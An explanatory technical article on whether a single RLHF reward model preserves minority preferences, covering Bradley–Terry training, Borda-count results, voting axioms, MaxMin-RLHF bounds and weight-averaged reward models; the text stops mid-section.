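# Can One Reward Model Represent Conflicting Preferences, or Must It Average Them Away?

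## What does it mean for one model to represent conflicting preferences?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to reflect how much people prefer the answer. Developers use reward models to train chat assistants because almost anyone can pick the better of two replies, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

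People disagree about which answer is better. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, but some reflects real differences in users' income, expertise and taste for bluntness. Criteria can also conflict within one person, as when the most helpful answer to a request is also a harmful one. A developer can train one reward model on all of these judgments, or train specialised reward models, each on the judgments of one group or on one criterion such as harmlessness, and then combine them. Either way, a single network scores every answer for everyone. Whether it still represents people in the minority depends largely on what "represent" means.

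### How judgments become a score

The standard method of training with a reward model dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT models of 2022, and Lambert (2025) describes it in three stages in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a text-predicting model on example answers so that it behaves like an assistant. They then collect comparisons between answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the assistant until its answers earn high scores from the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the comparison stage and had them rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking was split into pairs, so four answers gave 6 comparisons and nine gave 36. A language model can also compare the answers. Zhong, Shen and colleagues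 (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, describe an early system that learned helpfulness from human labels and harmlessness from machine-written ones.

Developers usually build the reward model itself out of a language model. They remove the last layer, which would predict the next word, and put in a small one that turns the network's final internal state into a single number. To connect these numbers to choices they rely on the Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption that the chance of preferring one answer is the logistic function of the margin. The margin m is the score of one answer minus the score of the other:

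P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m = r(A) − r(B)

A margin of 0 means even odds, and a margin of 2 means an 88% chance that a judge picks A. The model favours A when the margin is positive and B when it is negative. Adding five points to every score changes nothing, because the margin depends only on the difference between scores.

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer), a formula that doesn't include who made the choice. If the network scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer two points below, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the scores strongly in the other direction.

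In the last stage, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives a formula for the ideal outcome. Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by e^(βr), and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Here r is the answer's reward, and β measures how strongly training favours high reward.

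### An 80% majority and a 20% minority

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company whose assistant helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. In this example, 80% of users come from richer families and prefer answer A, which leaves the grant out. The other 20% need the money and prefer answer B, which explains it. The reward model receives the prompt and the answers, but not the family's income. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgment but does not reach the reward model.

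Now train one reward model on everyone's judgments. Each vote for A pulls the margin up, with a force equal to the probability that the model currently gives to B, and each vote for B pulls it down in the same manner. The forces balance when 0.8 × (1 − P) = 0.2 × P, that is, when P = 0.8. The margin then stands at ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. (With more than two answers the scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count.)

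The score records the split exactly, but not who holds which view or even whether there are two views. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that anonymous forced choices determine the split but nothing about the preferences behind it. An 80/20 split in favor of A could come from two fixed camps, from a uniform population in which everybody picks A four times out of five, or from a population in which 60% always pick A and 40% do not care and toss a coin.

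Asking the same person twice helps to distinguish fixed camps from a uniform population. In both cases, two strangers disagree 32% of the time, but people in fixed camps never contradict themselves, while people in the uniform population do so 32% of the time. To measure indifference, the developer has to let people decline to choose. Without such data, no training method can determine whether the 20% are a minority to respect or noise to filter out, because that information was lost in the data before any reward model existed.

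Developers often discard more information before training. Halpern and colleagues point out in their survey that many prominent systems reduce each pair to the majority's verdict. In the grant case, A would then win every recorded comparison, so the training loss would keep falling as A's margin grew, and the model could not learn even the size of the split.

A split of this kind is not unusual. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, about the rate expected if every pair of responses divided people 84 to 16. The InstructGPT team considered this agreement quite high. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard et al., 2024) cites the same figure as low and as a sign of noisy labels.

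How often the finished assistant mentions the grant depends on β and the starting model as well as the margin of ln 4. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, the policy formula gives odds of 4^β to 1 against mentioning it. With β = 1, the odds are 4 to 1, so the assistant mentions the grant to one student in five, matching the split in the population. With β = 5, the odds are 1,024 to 1.

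### Disputed pairs, and what accuracy hides

The majority and the minority rank the two grant answers in opposite order, so the answers form a disputed pair. When a developer combines the two groups' preferences, the result on such pairs can take different forms.

One way to combine conflicting preferences is to take a weighted mean of the groups' margins, so that disagreement shows only as a smaller margin. Suppose the majority's reward model gives A a margin of +2 over B, the minority's gives it −2, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted mean is then +1.2. The majority does not always win, because if the minority's margin were −10, the mean would be −0.4 and the combined model would choose B. A single model trained on judgments from the same two groups would still choose A, with a margin of about 0.87, because training averages probabilities instead of margins, and the minority's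 probability of choosing A cannot fall below zero however negative its margin is.

The other form is majority collapse, in which the combined model nearly always ranks disputed pairs as the majority does. The two forms can coincide, because when both groups' models give equally large margins, an 80/20 average ranks every disputed pair as the majority does.

Researchers mostly grade reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) observes. For disputed pairs this measure has an awkward property. Any single deterministic score puts A above B or B above A (ignoring ties), so it is right for one group and wrong for the other. Over any set of disputed pairs, therefore:

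majority accuracy + minority accuracy = 1

A single score forces this loss, and neither better data nor a better way of combining models removes it. Randomising does not help either. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) imagine a question that splits people 51 to 49. Always giving the more popular answer leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, while sampling answers in proportion to their popularity leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. They treat the choice as a game. In the grant case, a player who must pick an answer before learning who the user is can please at most 80% of people, but one who picks afterwards can please everyone, provided the camps are stable.

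Overall accuracy hides this and favors a model that always sides with the majority. Suppose that 10% of the pairs in a test are disputed and that the model ranks 90% of the remaining pairs correctly. If it always sides with the majority on the disputed pairs, its accuracy over all judges is 89%. If it sides with each group half the time, its accuracy is 86%. A developer choosing by overall accuracy would pick the first model, which is 91% accurate for the majority but 81% accurate for the minority, because it decides every disputed pair against the minority. Scoring the model separately for each group on the disputed pairs is necessary to detect this.

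### Three routes into one network

Pooled training means training one reward model on the judgments of all groups without labeling who made each judgment. Model merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned networks into one network of the same size, typically by averaging each weight across the networks. Multi-teacher distillation trains one student network to reproduce the outputs of several teacher networks. Unlike these three methods, an output ensemble keeps the models separate and averages their scores, which requires running every model each time.

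An output ensemble averages its models' scores exactly. Merging the models' weights may not produce that average, because a network's output does not change in proportion to its weights. Merging itself can therefore lose preferences that the averaged scores would have kept.

Much of the best-known evidence on these routes does not address disagreement between people. Ramé and colleagues merged reward models trained on the same preference data, with different settings and in a different order. They aimed to reduce the effect of inconsistent labels, but in anonymous data a minority's labels also look inconsistent. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) studies language models rather than reward models. It reports that merging models trained on single objectives often produces sharp trade-offs because their weights diverge when trained separately.

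Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, trained separate reward models for mathematics, code and safety and distilled them into one model. Adding safety data to a model trained jointly on mathematics and code lowered its mathematics accuracy by 2.96 points, while the distilled model lost 0.97. This is useful evidence about interference between skills, but it doesn't test conflicting preferences, because each example went only to the teacher for its subject and two teachers never gave opposite verdicts on the same pair. A mathematics problem is also easy to recognise from its text, whereas nothing in the question about college aid shows whether the student is rich or poor.

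### Four places where the conflict could survive

A reward model that always ranks the majority's preferred response higher may still represent the minority's preference. That information could be in the size of the margin between scores, in a distribution of scores, in an output that depends on the person, or in internal activations that don't affect the score. Each of these needs a separate test, because a model can have one without the others.

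**The size of the margin** represents a split in preferences if it is calibrated, meaning that the margin, converted into a probability, matches the share of people who prefer the answer across many pairs with known splits. In the grant example the probability should be 80%, and a reward model that gives 99% has lost the split even though its decision is the same. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) found that reward models' predictions track the share of users less closely on subjective examples, where the information matters most. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains language models that act as judges to state calibrated probabilities, partly with the Brier rule, which penalises the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. This rule favours stating the true split. In the grant example, a judge that gives 80% incurs an average penalty of 0.16, and one that gives 100% incurs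 0.20.

A distributional reward model outputs a range of possible scores for an answer instead of one number, and a set of reward functions can serve the same purpose. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for such sets called pairwise calibration. For every pair of answers, the weighted share of functions that score one higher should equal the share of annotators who prefer it. If 80% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, functions with 80% of the total weight should score A higher. A set can pass this test without its functions corresponding to actual people, because vote shares don't show whether the same people are in the minority on different questions. If two questions each split a population 80 to 20, the minorities could be the same people or entirely different people.

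**A conditional reward model's output depends on the person.** The model is told, or infers, whose preferences to apply, so it can rank A first for one student and B first for another, and the accuracy identity does not apply to it. The natural test is to score a person's held-out choices with their own setting and then with a stranger's, and measure how much accuracy drops. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports this test. For artificial users with planted preferences, accuracy was 40 percentage points higher with a user's own setting than with a stranger's. On two datasets of real people, PRISM and Community Alignment, the advantage was about zero. Adding an artificial preference to the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%, so the method could have found a strong personal signal there, though perhaps not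 a weak one.

Simple accuracy on personalised questions is a poorer test, because a model can beat chance without representing any conflict. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *Personalized RewardBench* from pairs of answers that differ mainly in how well they suit one particular user. The best model reached 75.94% in its strongest subject area without seeing any user profile. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal wishes and what people like in general. Their quality checks fit that explanation, since human raters also gave the rejected answers lower marks for general helpfulness.

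**Internal activations that the score ignores.** The final layer compresses thousands of internal numbers into one score, and the minority's ranking might be recoverable from the information it discards. Researchers can check by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input, and testing whether it predicts the minority's choices on disputed pairs it has not seen. In the artificial population of Eldagla and colleagues, the reward model's own score predicted 48% of choices, the best single readout for the whole population predicted 52%, and a readout fitted to each user predicted 91%. All three used the same frozen activations. But the planted tastes were themselves simple directions in those activations, so a simple readout was bound to do well given enough data. With real people, researchers would also need to compare the result with the same probe on an ordinary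 language model. Any network that processes text well will encode whether an answer mentions the Pell Grant, and that information alone may be enough to predict the minority's choices.

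## What does a single score learn from people who disagree?

The college-aid example has only two answers, so a pooled reward model favours the one with more votes. Most prompts have many possible answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, pooled training ranks them by a voting method called Borda count, which sometimes gives a minority its first choice and sometimes overrules people who have far more at stake than the majority.

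### Pooled training as a Borda election

An answer's Borda count is its average share of the vote over all the comparisons it could face. For a prompt with n possible answers,

BC(a) = (1/n) × Σ p(a, b), summed over all n answers b

Here p(a, b) is the share of judges who prefer a to b, and p(a, a) is ½. By the theorem, pooled training scores answer a above answer b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited judgments, spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give each answer any score.

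The proof extends the balance of forces from the two-answer case. With more answers, each one still has a single score but takes part in several comparisons, so the forces balance only in total:

Σ P(a preferred to c) = Σ p(a, c), summed over the other answers c

If every pair were compared once, the left side would be the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side would be a's actual average number of wins. Training therefore matches each answer's total wins, not its result in each comparison. Raising an answer's score improves its chances against every rival, so a higher score always means a higher predicted total. Ranking answers by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by total wins, which is the order of their Borda counts.

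Halpern and colleagues trace the balance condition to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. The condition applies equally to real differences of opinion and to a chess player's off days, because the loss formula treats both the same way.

### When the majority's favourite loses

Suppose that 60% of judges rank three answers A, B, C, in that order, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The Borda counts are:

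- A: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.57
- B: (0.4 + 0.5 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.63
- C: (0.4 + 0 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.30

B wins, although 60% of judges put A first. Solving the balance condition for this case gives scores of 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, and these scores misstate all three comparisons:

| Comparison | Actual share | Probability from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
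| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A's fitted probabilities of beating B and C still add up to 120%, as its actual vote shares do. But the fit understates A's share against B and overstates its share against C by the same amount. Anyone who read the margin between A and B as a measure of opinion would conclude that most people prefer B.

A is also a Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other answer in a head-to-head vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose such a winner among the known faults that reward learning inherits from Borda. Here that failure helps the 40% minority, who get their first choice instead of their last, while the majority gets its second choice. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, and note the usual criticism that it rewards blandness. So the theory does not predict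 majority collapse for every disputed pair.

The minority can't rely on this protection, because it depends on C. Without C, only the 60/40 vote between A and B remains, and A wins by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. In general, the ranking depends on how often each answer appears in the comparisons, so it can flip even if nobody's opinion of A or B changes. Applying the formula to unequal frequencies shows that B beats A only if C makes up more than a fifth of the answers.

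This matters because developers usually get candidate answers by sampling a language model, which tends to produce many paraphrases of the same few replies. If a sample contains four versions of A, one B and one C, each version of A has a Borda count of 0.53 and B has 0.52, so the majority's favourite ranks first again. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia and co-workers that near-duplicates can change the scores in this way, together with a repair that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. Using the repair requires choosing a measure of how similar two answers are.

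Judges can also exploit the rule. If the 60% pretend to prefer C to B, the Borda counts become 0.57 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.43 for B, and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences. A contractor paid by the hour has little to gain from misreporting, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might benefit.

### The score ignores how much people care

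Suppose that reading about the Pell Grant is worth 10 points to a student from a poorer family and −1 point to a student from a richer family, who finds it annoying. If 20% of students are from poorer families, the average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so an assistant that maximised average benefit would mention the grant. But pooled training favours leaving it out, because 80% of the votes go that way.

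Siththaranjan and colleagues give a formula that explains the difference. An answer's Borda count equals its average percentile across the judges' individual rankings. Pooled training in effect replaces how much a person values an answer with how many other answers that person would rank below it. Raising the poorer students' benefit from 10 points to 10,000 would not change the result. Ignoring intensity can be a safeguard as well as a fault. A rule that added up raw intensities would let a few people with extreme views decide for everyone, which Siththaranjan and colleagues consider dangerous.

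They also tested the effect in a small simulation with answers numbered from 0 to 1. Every judge values an answer below 0.8 at its own number. Above 0.8, half the judges value an answer at twice its number and the other half value it at zero, so its average value is still its number. But the Borda count falls from 0.90 to 0.45 as the number passes 0.8, and the answer with the highest average value has the same Borda count as an answer worth 0.45. The model's learned scores closely followed the Borda counts and departed from the average values.

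Theorem 3.2 in the same paper shows that pooled training does rank answers by average value if hidden context acts like random noise. Specifically, each answer's deviations from its average value must be independent of the other answers' deviations and follow the same distribution, and small differences between the deviations must be possible. Ordinary carelessness might meet these conditions. The grant example does not, because opinions of the answer that explains the grant range from −1 to 10, while everybody is indifferent to the answer that omits it.

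In general, no algorithm can recover the average value from the same votes (Theorem 3.4). The proof uses two answers, A and B, where A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, so B is better on average. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so B is worse on average. Both populations split 50/50 between A and B, and their comparison data are identical however much a developer collects. Replacing the single score with something richer would not help, because the missing information is not in the data.

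The proof assumes that people always pick the answer they value more. If they sometimes slip, their mistakes reveal a little about intensity, because people slip less often when they care a lot. Halpern and colleagues report results by Gölz and co-workers on how much this helps. Suppose each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with a consistency η that is higher when people make fewer mistakes. The loss is measured as the best achievable average value divided by the average value of the answer that pooled training puts first. In the worst case, this ratio is at least about η when η is large, and at most proportional to η². Any method that uses one anonymous comparison per person has a worst case of at least about η/2. A large part of the loss is therefore unavoidable with such data, but the standard method's worst case is at least about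 twice this lower bound.

Developers can collect better data. The same survey cites work showing that, under certain assumptions about voters' preferences, two comparisons per person can be enough to reconstruct the different types of voter. It also cites work showing that the time people take to choose carries information about how strongly they feel.

### Mixed groups do not fit the Bradley–Terry model

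The three-answer fit went wrong because no set of scores could reproduce the votes. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) worked out exactly when scores can. Comparison data determine the probability that one answer beats the other in each pair. A score can reproduce these probabilities only if each answer can be assigned a positive number so that the odds of one answer beating another equal the ratio of their numbers. The odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must therefore equal the odds of A over C.

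Mixing two groups usually breaks this rule, even if each group obeys it perfectly. Suppose 80% of judges prefer A to B and B to C with odds of 9 to 1 each, and therefore A to C with odds of 81 to 1. The other 20% have exactly the opposite preferences. In the pooled data, 74% of votes favour A over B and 74% favour B over C, or odds of about 2.8 to 1 for each pair. Under the rule, the odds of A over C should then be 8.1 to 1. They are only 3.8 to 1, because A's share of the vote can't exceed 80% when the other 20% of judges have the opposite preferences.

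Pukdee and colleagues proved that when no score can match the probabilities exactly, training picks the closest set of probabilities that a score can produce. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. A topic with few comparisons therefore has little influence on the result.

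They also found that learning needs more data when the true margins are small or when few comparisons link the answers to one another. Disagreement shrinks the pooled margin, so a finite dataset is likely to be least reliable on closely divided questions. This problem is separate from deciding which side should prevail.

### Does reward learning respect majorities?

Voting theorists judge a rule by axioms, which are properties a reasonable rule should have. Three come up repeatedly in research on reward models. Unanimity, also called Pareto optimality, requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Condorcet consistency requires a Condorcet winner, if there is one, to come first. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists. The three-answer example violates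 both majority axioms, since a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C.

Sometimes no single score can agree with every majority. If a third of judges rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle. All three answers have the same Borda count, so pooled training gives them equal scores and predicts a 50/50 split on every pair, although each pair splits 67/33.

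If three judges each rank three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings form such a cycle, which is under 6%. With more answers, there are more triples in which a cycle could occur. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, cite a result by Liu and co-workers that even with three judges, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) draws on the same work to call reward-based alignment statistically fragile. But one cycle in a huge set of answers does not invalidate the ranking of the rest, and real opinions are less varied than random ones, so these results are a poor guide to how often cycles affect decisions in practice.

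To explain why RLHF works well if it breaks these axioms, Xiao and colleagues point out that developers usually pay only one person to judge each pair. Every recorded vote is then unanimous, with a share of either 0% or 100%. They proved that in this case the fitted scores satisfy both majority axioms, so an answer that wins all of its recorded comparisons gets the highest score.

The "majority" in this theorem is the one person who judged the pair. In the three-answer example, suppose that a different randomly chosen judge labels each pair. A, the population's majority favourite, wins both of its comparisons and comes first only 36% of the time. B comes first 40% of the time, and the other 24% of the time the votes form a cycle and all three answers tie. The scores are faithful to the recorded votes in every case. A reward model also has to learn from many prompts at once. If it treated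 thousands of similar prompts alike, their labels would average out to the population's shares, and the scores would again produce the Borda ranking.

For developers who collect several votes per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose training only on which answer the majority preferred. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head contests they win. The method satisfies unanimity and the majority axioms when every judge has ranked all the answers. In the example, A now comes first, so the 40% get their last choice. The rule that better respects the majority therefore protects the minority less well here. Xiao and colleagues recognise this tension. They also propose an axiom meant to ensure fairness between groups, and show that standard RLHF fails it.

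A reward model can get a preference wrong even when every judge shares it. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and co-workers studied linear reward models, which score each answer by a weighted sum of a fixed set of features. They proved that the best-fitting linear model can rank answer B above answer A even though all the judges prefer A.

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) use an example to show how a model can misrank answers even when it learns from only one judge. In a version with concrete features and numbers, the judge's satisfaction is half an answer's detail plus its accuracy. One alternative has 1 more unit of detail than a baseline answer. Another has 0.01 less detail and 0.01 more accuracy than the baseline, so the judge slightly prefers it to the baseline. If the model's weight vector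 must have a fixed length, the model fits the judge's comparisons best by putting nearly all the weight on detail, because the comparisons involving the first alternative have much larger differences. The model then ranks the baseline above the second alternative, even though the judge prefers the second alternative.

In practice, disagreement creates this budget without anyone imposing it. When some judges prefer A and others prefer B, training penalizes a large score gap in either direction, which holds down the weights on the features that divide people. The compromise on a large disputed difference can then outweigh a small difference on which everyone agrees. Hollender and Kraiczy show that some more flexible reward functions have the same fault. They also show that, under suitable assumptions, linear models again match unanimous preferences if the comparisons are chosen so that the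 differences between answers are equally large and point evenly in all directions, although these models can still go against majorities.

With thousands of human judges, perfect agreement is rare, so this fault may matter little. Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters more when the "voters" are a handful of written principles. An answer could then earn a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025), a short summary of the linear results, describes one rule that avoids the problem, a variant of Copeland that satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines the trade-offs of imposing such axioms on a linear reward model.

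### How far is the pooled score from each group's own?

The Borda theorem gives the order of the answers but not how much each group loses. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) try to bound this loss. They start from the fact that the target of pooled training is an average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. With two groups, this average differs from one group's own probability by (1 − η) times the difference between the groups, where η is that group's share. In the college-aid example, the pooled probability of preferring A is 80%, which is 20 points from the richer students' own probability and 80 points from the poorer students'.

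Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into a bound on the reward model's weights. They assume a linear reward model with weights φ, and features whose length is at most D. If φ* are the weights that pooled training would find with unlimited data and φ_u are the ideal weights for group u, then

‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η) / (4D)

With two groups, ε is the distance between their preference probabilities. With more groups, ε is how much further group u is from a chosen reference group than the next-furthest group is. The bound therefore concerns groups with distinctive preferences. These groups need not be small, but the bound grows as a group's share shrinks.

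A second theorem carries the mismatch over to the assistant. The alignment gap is how much reward, by the group's own reward function and after the penalty for moving away from the starting model, a group loses because developers trained the assistant on the pooled score instead of the group's. The paper gives the bound

gap ≥ λ / (64β²L) × ε(1 − η) / D²

Here λ reflects how varied the features are, and L is larger when the policy gives some answers a very low probability. The penalty for moving away from the starting model has strength β, so a high β means weak optimisation, the opposite of its meaning in the earlier policy formula.

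The exact constant is unreliable. The proof squares the mismatch between the weights, so the factor ε(1 − η) should be squared too, which makes the guaranteed gap smaller. The proof also assumes that a single score can reproduce the pooled probabilities, and the 80/20 mixture above shows that it often can't. The qualitative conclusion doesn't depend on either step. If the pooled margin on some pair differs from the group's own margin, the policy that is best for the pooled score is worse for the group than its own best policy.

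Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it rules out only a single reward model that is ideal for every group when their preference probabilities differ. Suppose there are two equal groups, one preferring A 90% of the time and the other 60%. The pooled model prefers A 75% of the time, so it agrees with both groups that A is better. Under the theorem this is still a failure, because the model doesn't match either group's probability exactly. The theorem also doesn't show that the gap is large. If some features are redundant, λ is zero and the bound disappears. And it doesn't rule out one assistant that serves both groups tolerably well, which Chakraborty and colleagues go on to train using several reward models.

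### What happens as a minority shrinks

Their experiment is more informative about decisions. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users, one that wanted answers an elementary school pupil could understand and one that wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could follow. They trained a single reward model on the pooled judgments and varied the ratio of the two groups. The last column of this table weights its accuracy on each group by the group's size in the training data.

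| Majority : minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2 : 1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.648 |
| 6 : 1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.685 |
| 10 : 1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.689 |

As the ratio went from 1:1 to 10:1, the minority's accuracy fell from 0.704 to 0.42, while the majority's rose from 0.668 to 0.716. About three quarters of the minority's loss had already happened at 2:1, when it still made up a third of users. Yet the weighted accuracy is almost the same at 10:1 as at 1:1. A developer who tested the model on a representative sample of users would have noticed nothing. (Chakraborty and colleagues report the plain average of the two groups, which falls from 0.686 to 0.568 and does show the damage.)

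The model's accuracy for the minority is 0.42, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Having less data about minority users would, on its own, only pull accuracy down towards 0.5. To score below that, the model must have learned something that runs against the minority's preferences. It ranks 58% of their pairs backwards, so reversing all its decisions would raise its accuracy for them to 0.58.

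The harm seems to carry over to the finished assistant. Using 50 prompts, GPT-4 judged by each group's taste whether assistants trained on these pooled scores beat the model they started from. The minority's win rate fell from 52% at 1:1 to 45% at 10:1, where the trained assistant was slightly worse for them than the starting model. At 10:1, the minority win rate was 46% for concise against thorough and 45% for friendly against unfriendly. With 50 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points, so no single result is convincing, although all three moved in the same direction.

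These numbers don't show whether the model averaged the groups' preferences or collapsed to the majority's. The paper doesn't report accuracy on disputed pairs separately, and the two accuracies add up to more than 1 at every ratio, so they also include correct predictions on pairs where the groups agreed. The users were simulated, with ten test users per group, so the size of the effect is uncertain for real people.

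A smaller experiment in the same paper used GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews. The 80% majority wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, while the 20% minority wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. These preferences were compatible, since a review can be both short and positive, but an assistant trained on the pooled score wrote very positive reviews and ignored the wish for brevity. If the majority chooses at random between two equally positive reviews and the minority always picks the shorter one, the shorter one gets 60% of the votes, so an accurate pooled score should favour it. The loss of brevity must therefore have come from something other than the use of a single score, such as imperfect fitting, the data, or the way that training the assistant magnified the majority's larger margins.

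Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a similar test with two criteria instead of two groups. They trained reward models based on Llama 2, a language model from Meta, on Anthropic's public dataset of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. They checked how often each model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one, using 187 pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful reply 52.4% of the time, and one trained only on harmlessness did so 3.7% of the time. A model trained on both fell in between, at 25.1%. It still judged helpfulness fairly well on ordinary prompts, with 68.2% accuracy against 72.6% for the helpfulness model.

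To get this result, Siththaranjan and colleagues first had to stop the prompts from revealing which criterion applied. In the original dataset, most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and most in the helpfulness half were innocent requests. A model trained on both halves could use the prompt to infer which criterion applied, so a single score could represent both with little interference. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

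## Does merging the weights of specialised reward models keep minority decisions?

A developer who trains one reward model per group, or one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, avoids pooled training but still has to combine the finished models. Merging their weights gives a single network that takes less compute to run than an output ensemble. Its margins may be close to the ensemble's, which are the weighted mean of the individual models' margins, or considerably worse for the minority.

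### Why averaging weights works at all

In an 80/20 merge, a weight of 0.30 in the majority's model and 0.50 in the minority's becomes 0.34. The merged network is not guaranteed to work. The units in a hidden layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes, so two networks trained separately may represent the same feature in different units. If the first unit detects brevity and the second politeness in one network, and the order is reversed in the other, each averaged unit detects a mixture of both.

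A shared starting network largely prevents this. Both reward models begin as copies of one pre-trained language model, and fine-tuning changes their weights only slightly, so each unit keeps roughly the same function in both. Ramé and colleagues, who introduced weight averaging for reward models under the name WARM, point out that it fails for networks trained from scratch, even when they start from the same random weights. They also started their models with the same final layer, which they had first trained with the rest of the network frozen. If the groups have opposed preferences, the developer would have to decide whose judgments to use to train that layer.

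Researchers call two networks linearly mode connected if accuracy doesn't sag on the straight line between them. For weights φ₁ and φ₂ and any mixing weight λ between 0 and 1, this means

Acc((1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂) ≥ (1 − λ) Acc(φ₁) + λ Acc(φ₂)

The WARM experiments tested this on reward models that score summaries. A larger language model, PaLM-L, labelled the preferences, and the reward models differed in the order of their data, their learning rates or their starting checkpoints. On 92,000 comparisons of summaries from other models, the averaged networks met the condition. They were also harder to exploit. A language model trained with an average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model.

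Linear mode connectivity, which requires a merged model's accuracy to be at least the weighted average of the original models' accuracies, can't carry over unchanged to groups that disagree. Suppose one model ranks every disputed pair as the majority does and another ranks every disputed pair as the minority does. With 80/20 weights, the merged model must score at least 80% by the majority's judgments and at least 20% by the minority's. These two accuracies add up to 100%, so the merged model must match the majority on exactly 80% of disputed pairs, and the proportion must equal the mixing weight at every other setting too. But if the two models' margins are equally large, their weighted mean matches the majority on every pair. Majority collapse is therefore a failure of connectivity on the minority's judgments, and a test in which all the models learned from the same judgments cannot detect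 it.

### A fifth becomes a twenty-fifth

When two networks' weights are close together, merging them gives nearly the same scores as averaging the networks' outputs (ensembling), because over a short enough distance a network's output changes almost in proportion to the change in its weights. Ramé and colleagues found that the two methods had almost the same accuracy on ordinary data, about 76%. To explain the remaining differences, they analysed a two-layer toy reward model.

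In the toy model, the first layer either extracts a feature of the answer, such as brevity, or ignores it, and the second layer rewards only what the first has extracted. Each layer is assigned 1 if it uses the feature and 0 if it ignores it, and the feature's strength is the product of the two values. The strength is therefore 1 × 1 = 1 in a model that has learned the feature and 0 × 0 = 0 in a model that hasn't. The share of models that have learned it is p.

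An output ensemble multiplies through each model's layers before averaging, so the feature counts p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. Merging averages the weights of each layer before multiplying, so the first layer extracts the feature at strength p, the second rewards it at strength p, and the feature counts p × p = p². With L layers it counts p to the power L, because each averaged layer multiplies the signal by p.

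Now let 80% of the models come from the majority and 20% from the minority. (The same arithmetic applies to two models with mixing weights of 0.8 and 0.2.)

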